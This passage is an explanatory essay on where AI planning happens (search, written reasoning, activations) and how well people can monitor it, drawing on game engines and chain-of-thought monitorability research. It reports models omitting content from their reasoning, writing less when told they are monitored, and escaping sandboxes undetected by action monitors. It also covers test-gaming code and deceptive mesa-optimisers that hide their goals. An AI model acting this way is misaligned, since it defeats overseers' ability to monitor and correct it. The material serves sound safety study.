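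It is therefore hard to defend a single figure for how long a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning. When researchers fitted a curve to GPT-6 Astra's results on 31 sets of short-answer tasks, the curve implied that the model would solve half of the problems that take a person two and a half hours. But the model had scored at least 98% on ten sets of tasks in the wider suite, and there were too few long problems to show where it would start to fail. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of longer problems and assumed the model would fail them all, which cut the estimate to 19 minutes. They thought 15 to 40 minutes was likely. The ranking of the two models is much more certain than either number.

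Adding a list of 500 counting numbers to a competition problem also raised the same model's accuracy by about 12 percentage points, although the numbers contained no information about the problem. This is probably because the network performs calculations at every token it reads and can use the extra calculations to work on the problem. The networks that play Sokoban similarly benefit from extra processing steps.

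### Why models need less text

Much of the improvement seems to come from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Developers measure success at this with perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ))

Here p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and n is the number of tokens. A lower perplexity means better predictions. If a model gave two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125, its perplexity would be 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

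In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining were better at reasoning without text, and that some changes to the network's architecture also helped. In a LessWrong post, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence for the link between perplexity and reasoning without text, and calls on all the leading labs to publish how the two are related in their own models.

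OpenAI's perplexity figures suggest when its models' intuition improved. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that the figures differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the shift to models that write out their reasoning. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the gain was huge by GPT-6.2.

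In game-engine terms, OpenAI's models first grew stronger mainly by searching more, and then their evaluation improved. The analogy is loose because later training also improves a model's judgement. The perplexity figures are uncertain because OpenAI measured them on only a small amount of text, and a change in how its models divide text into tokens may have distorted the comparison between models. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts it.

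Some of GPT-6 Astra's jump may come from its architecture, reportedly a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Looping lets the model do more successive steps of calculation without writing anything, which weakens the argument that a long calculation has to pass through text. OpenAI reportedly attributes the model's lower readability to its greater capability rather than to looping. No published experiment has separated these two explanations by training the same model with and without loops at that scale.

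### How much the text reveals

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the term monitorability for how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Written reasoning has been the most useful of that evidence. OpenAI found that monitors reading only a model's actions and final outputs did far worse than monitors reading its reasoning, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor. In another test, GPT-6 Astra checked records of other agents' work for sabotage. With false alarms held to 1.5%, it caught 54% of cases from actions alone and 99% when it could also read the reasoning.

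OpenAI's researchers noted that a developer could replace a large model that writes little with a smaller one that writes more. The smaller model would be about as capable and easier to monitor, but it would cost more to run. This trade-off is much like the one Jones found between training and search in Hex.

A model's written reasoning is a poorer guide to what it is doing if it can choose what to leave out. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little of this ability. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better at leaving out specified content when explicitly told to, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning (training by reward)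 and training on text written by other models can both increase this ability.

Developers report the same decline in their own products. The Stack quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra as reporting "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of its reasoning compared with earlier models. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told they were being monitored.

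Monitoring actions is becoming less reliable too. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off, but it still refused to try in 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

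AISI's technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for actions that are hard to hide or require long reasoning.

Some of the loss may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this with mutual information:

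I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y before anyone reads the reasoning C, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model seems equally likely to approve or reject a request before the reasoning is read, H(Y) is 1 bit. If reading the reasoning makes one outcome 90% likely, 0.47 bits remain, so reading it removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty.

The reward needs no monitor and no labelled examples of bad behaviour, so the model isn't trained to satisfy a particular monitor. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because training had compressed it, and monitoring improved in all three.

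However, reasoning can predict an answer well without revealing how the model reached it. For example, a model that stated its decision in the first sentence would score highly. The researchers had also deliberately trained the three models in ways that made their reasoning less readable, so the models' recovery doesn't show that the method would work on a model that writes less because it can solve the problem without writing.

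## What the engine record implies for future agents and their oversight

How much of a future agent's planning people can read depends on where the planning happens. The history of game engines supports three predictions: agents will keep explicit search, networks will absorb it, or search and networks will keep improving each other.

### Persistence, absorption and feedback

The argument that explicit search will persist is that it makes even strong networks stronger. Every TCEC champion has used it. AlphaGo Zero, KataGo, Leela and Braun's small chess network all played far better with search than without it. Search examines the current position, so it can find a good move that the network's learned patterns would rule out. If this holds outside games, developers will always be able to improve an agent by letting it search, and competition will push them to do so.

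The view that search will remain useful would look wrong if a network without search won a major engine title, or if the gain from search kept shrinking towards zero as networks improved. There is a hint of such shrinking in chess. In DeepMind's tournament, search added less to Leela's policy than to AlphaZero's, which was weaker. In Go, however, each doubling of search added about as much to a strong KataGo network as to a weak one.

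The case for absorption is that a network can learn the results of a search. DeepMind's chess transformer learned from Stockfish's scores and played well without tree search. In Hex, extra training replaced search at a steady rate. Without written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra solves problems that earlier models couldn't. On the strongest version of this view, agents will do nearly all their planning within single passes through the network and rarely need to search.

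Long forced sequences are the best evidence against the idea that networks can absorb search through training. A Leela transformer without search became much less reliable as checkmates got longer. If much larger networks showed the same decline, absorption would have a firm limit. Absorption also takes extra training, which is worthwhile only if the agent will use what it learns many times, so rare and difficult problems should be the last ones worth absorbing.

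One prediction is that better networks will make search more effective, and better searches will in turn give the networks better training data. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, and Stockfish's small network now learns from positions that a Leela network has scored. This feedback would fail if search stopped finding better moves than the network suggested, or if it kept feeding the network's mistakes back to it as training data. Ordinary self-play never corrected KataGo's misjudgement of rings of stones, which is a small example of such a failure.

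The feedback prediction, that networks absorb what earlier searches found and new searches start from what the networks learned, best fits the champions since 2017. It also explains why there is good evidence for both of the other predictions. But these champions all play games with exact rules and a definite winner, which most work doesn't have.

### When search pays

Search worked well in games under four conditions.

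- **Exact rules.** A chess program knows exactly what position follows each move. Suppose an agent instead had to predict the effects of its actions and got each step right 95% of the time. If the errors were independent, it would predict a whole 20-step sequence correctly only 36% of the time.
- **Cheap evaluation.** A search needs to compare unfinished lines quickly. Go programs had exact rules for decades but stayed weak because they couldn't judge positions.
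- **A clear result.** The rules settle who won, so nobody has to judge whether a line of play succeeded.
- **Time to think.** The board doesn't change while an engine is calculating, and trying a bad move inside the search costs nothing.

Other tasks meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | Proving theorems | Writing software | Acting among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | yes, in a formal language | mostly, by running the program | no |
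| Cheap evaluation | only of finished proofs | partly, through tests | no |
| Clear result | yes | as far as the tests go | often slow or disputed |
| Time to think | yes | usually, until release | often not |

Theorem proving is the closest to a board game. In a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so a search can't pass off a false proof as a valid one. But it is hard to judge how close an unfinished proof is to success, and there are far more possible steps than in Go. A prover therefore depends heavily on learned intuition to suggest steps. Checking the proof also doesn't establish that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

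Software development is less suited to extensive search than chess. An agent can run its program, read the errors and undo a change, but if the tests take a minute, it can try only 1,440 versions a day on one machine, while Stockfish examines hundreds of millions of positions a second. A coding agent therefore has to start from good proposals and will test relatively few alternatives.

Tests are also an imperfect evaluation, and search makes their flaws matter more. Jones noticed that extra training computation raised a Hex player's chances of winning just as it would in a simple game of chance. In that game, each player draws one random number for each unit of computation it has, and the highest number wins. Extra draws help because it is clear which number is highest. If a coding agent generates more candidate programs and keeps whichever passes the most tests, it also becomes more likely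 to find one that passes without doing what the user wanted.

Tasks that involve acting among people meet the fewest conditions. Other people know things the agent doesn't, change their behaviour in response to it, and may remember a failed attempt. Poker and Diplomacy have some of these difficulties, but they also have exact rules and a clear result.

### Poker, where positions have no fixed value

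A chess engine can stop searching at some depth and score the position it has reached. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) shows why this fails when some information is hidden from the players. Its example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets two points instead of one if either player chose scissors. The best strategy is to play rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

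Suppose a program playing rock, paper, scissors looks one move ahead and assumes that its opponent will play the best strategy, which is to choose each move at random with equal probability. All three moves then have an expected value of zero, so the program might as well play rock every time. The opponent can then win by always playing paper. The program is wrong to give each position a fixed value, because the value depends on how the opponent responds to the program's whole strategy.

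The solution is to let the opponent choose among several strategies at the point where the search stops. The opponent has to make the same choice in all positions it can't tell apart. These are the program's average points per game if the opponent can choose any of the three moves:

| Program's strategy | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0 | −1 | +2 | −1 |
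| One third each | −0.33 | +0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| 40% rock, 40% paper, 20% scissors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A search that maximises the worst case now finds the right mixture.

Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe how it worked:

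1. Before the match, it computed a "blueprint" strategy for a simplified game that grouped similar hands and bets together. The full game has about 10^161 decision points, far too many to go through even once.
2. In the later betting rounds, it searched the rest of the hand in more detail, without grouping any cards.
3. It extended the blueprint in places where its opponents' bets had revealed gaps.

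Libratus won the 120,000-hand match by a large margin. Earlier programs that relied only on a simplified version of the game had been strong but not superhuman. This contrast supports the persistence prediction in a game with hidden cards.

But its search couldn't treat the rest of a hand as a separate problem. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains that the best strategy in one part of the game can depend on parts that play never reaches. For example, if a player bets only with the best possible hand, everyone else will fold.

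Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's program for six players, worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding before acting on its actual cards. Where its search stopped looking ahead, it assumed each player could choose among four strategies: the blueprint, which was computed in advance, and versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* reports that computing the blueprint took 12,400 processor-core hours, which would have cost about $144 in the cloud. Libratus had needed millions of core hours, partly because it relied on its blueprint for the first half of each hand. Searching earlier in the hand let Pluribus use a much rougher blueprint.

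In 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25, so the 95% confidence interval just includes zero. In a second experiment, two professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Together, the two results are good evidence that Pluribus was stronger than the professionals.

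No theorem guarantees Pluribus's success in six-player poker. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, but this doesn't hold with six players. Pluribus also never adapted to its opponents, which was acceptable in poker but would be a serious limitation in a negotiation.

### Diplomacy, where a program has to model people

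In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and their promises aren't binding. Cicero, a program by Meta, played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero, which combined a language model with a planning program. Cicero inferred other players' beliefs and intentions from their messages, planned its moves, and wrote messages that supported its plans. It could calculate from the rules exactly what a set of moves would do, but it needed a learned model of people to predict which moves they would make. Errors in that model would affect every plan built on it.

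The league score measures the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the planning contributed. It does show that a program can use planning when dealing with people, at least where the possible moves are limited and the rules determine what happens. An agent conducting a real negotiation would also have to predict which moves are available.

### Where people can read a plan

Planning can happen in a program that runs a search around a network, in text the model writes, or in the network's activations. Each leaves a different record:

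| Place | Record | What the record omits | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer program | moves tried, scores and visit counts | reasons for the scores | logs, replays, forcing a rejected move |
| Written text | reasoning in words | whatever the model didn't write | human readers, automatic monitors, editing the text |
| Activations | every number in every layer | what the numbers mean | probes, patching, extracted features |

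An outer program leaves the most exact record, but an engine's full tree is too large to read. A person reading one position a second without a break would need about 16 years to read what Stockfish searches in one second on the fastest machines. Engines also overwrite much of the tree as they search, and usually display only the expected line of play and its score.

Even a complete log would have gaps, because alpha-beta search can reject a move without finding its actual value. A person can fill a gap by playing the rejected move and letting the engine search for the best reply. That usually produces one short line to read instead of millions.

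The scores at the ends of the lines are harder to check when they come from a neural evaluation. Someone who inspected KataGo's search during a ring attack would have seen many sensible-looking lines that ended in high scores, with nothing in the tree to show that those scores were wrong. In poker, a reader would also need to know what the program would have done with other cards, since bluffing makes sense only as part of a whole strategy.

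A search around a language model could be easier to read than a game engine's, because it might compare a few dozen proposals in plain language instead of millions of positions. With a design like Cicero's, an overseer could also compare the agent's messages with its planned moves. But the network still generates and evaluates the proposals.

Written reasoning can include the reasons that a search tree lacks. But the model may leave out what determined its answer, and recent models need to write less than earlier ones did. An overseer can test whether a written step matters by changing it and checking whether the answer changes, but can't do this for steps the model didn't write down.

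Activations leave nothing out, but they are unlabeled, so the researchers who studied Leela had to know the correct sequence of moves in advance. Jenner doubts that a vague, general understanding of how such a network works would directly help much with safety. It might help people find the parts that matter, but probes could often find them more easily.

If persistence is right, much of an agent's planning will stay in trees or text that people can at least inspect. Absorption would move that planning into activations, where the tools for inspecting it are weakest. Feedback would leave some planning in trees or text and move some into activations. When better training lets a smaller search achieve the same result, the tree is easier to read but contains less of the reasoning behind the move.

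### Learned optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers what could go wrong if a network learned to search internally. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Stockfish is an optimiser because its programmers built it to search this way. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the optimising.

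Training is also an optimiser, since it searches for network weights that score well. If the resulting network is an optimiser too, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser. Its objective could differ from the one used in training.

They used a simple model to explain why varied tasks might favour such networks. Suppose an agent faces N situations that each need a completely different strategy. Training can supply a total of P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the number of strategies still under consideration. It can use f(x) of them to build an internal search that contributes x bits in any situation, and divide the rest among the situations. The total for each situation is

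(P − f(x)) / N + x

In an invented example, P = 1,000 and f(x) = 10x. With five situations, each gets 200 − x bits, so the best choice is no internal search. With 100 situations, each gets 10 + 0.9x bits, which comes to 10 without search and 100 if training devotes all of P to search.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It assumes that situations have nothing in common, which favours search. But chess networks play well in positions they have never seen, so what they learn in one position helps in others.

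Hubinger and colleagues also predicted that a network that played chess well by itself would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. Studies of Leela partly support this, since its network uses information about later moves. But they haven't found an explicit objective in it, and Jenner never expected one. A network could compare lines using many chess-specific rules of thumb without representing the goal of winning.

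Hubinger and colleagues suggested that hard-coded Monte Carlo tree search might make it less necessary for a network to learn its own internal search. That would be a safety advantage of keeping explicit search. But Leela's network learned to look ahead even though its developers trained it for use with this kind of search, so the effect is limited. Training the network to predict the results of searches may even have encouraged it to look ahead.

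The safety concern is that an agent's internal search may pursue a different goal from the one its developers intended. Developers might train an agent to reach the door in a series of mazes where all the doors are red. An agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things would behave identically in those mazes. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the second agent would skilfully head for the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment" for the task of making the internal objective match the training objective. In the worst case they describe, an agent with a different objective behaves well during training because doing so helps it pursue that objective later.

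Penalising computation time would discourage internal search, since ready-made rules of thumb run faster. But if a network searched anyway, the penalty could favour a simple substitute for the intended goal. For example, a network meant to find doors might look for red objects instead, because checking for red is quicker than working out what counts as a door.

### Redirecting a model's search

If a network did contain a general search, people might be able to change its goal. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), under the name "Just Retarget the Search":

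1. Find the network's own concept for what people want it to aim at, such as the user's intention.
2. Find the part of the network that searches for plans and can accept different goals.
3. Rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

This would remove the inner alignment problem, because people would set the internal goal directly. They would still have to choose a good one, and Wentworth didn't think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

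Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that search requires too much computation to determine most of what a model does. A model can't compare 10^100 plans using 10^15 operations. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but its behaviour would depend mostly on which plans it generated.

Game engines support this objection. AlphaZero's policy network directs most of the search to a few moves. If someone changed only the value network's goal, the policy network would still favor moves that help to win at chess. Another commenter imagined changing Stockfish's goal to having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. The alpha-beta code would still run, but someone would have to build replacements for the evaluation and the database of solved endgames, which would be useless for the new goal.

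Wentworth replied that good search doesn't mean listing plans one by one. *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) gives the example of planning a trip to the shops. A person with a busy calendar first finds a free time, then picks a shop near wherever they will be, and so never considers most of the possible plans.

He also argued that many useful shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, you can ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide to how far you have to go, and the same method works for any destination. Leela has both kinds of shortcut. Its attention heads that follow how a rook or knight moves would be useful for almost any goal on a chessboard, but its preference for a safe king would not.

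By the end of the exchange, Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly have the design Wentworth described, with a search that calls itself to solve smaller problems. He still expected real systems to be more specialised and to rely less on search.

The proposal also depends on finding the concept and the search. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that a network's concepts for what people care about could be very fuzzy, even if they exist. *Searching for Search* objects that researchers don't know what "search" would look like inside a network, since the possible algorithms go far beyond the familiar examples. Jenner considered it "quite unlikely" that Leela contains a search that accepts different goals, although the study didn't look for one directly.

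Finding the goal could be useful even if nobody could change it. One commenter suggested that developers could stop when they found a bad goal, adjust the training and start again. A deceptive model might hide its goal from their tools, so they would have to start checking early in training, before it could do that. The chess studies are still far from this, since they haven't identified a goal even in a fully trained network.
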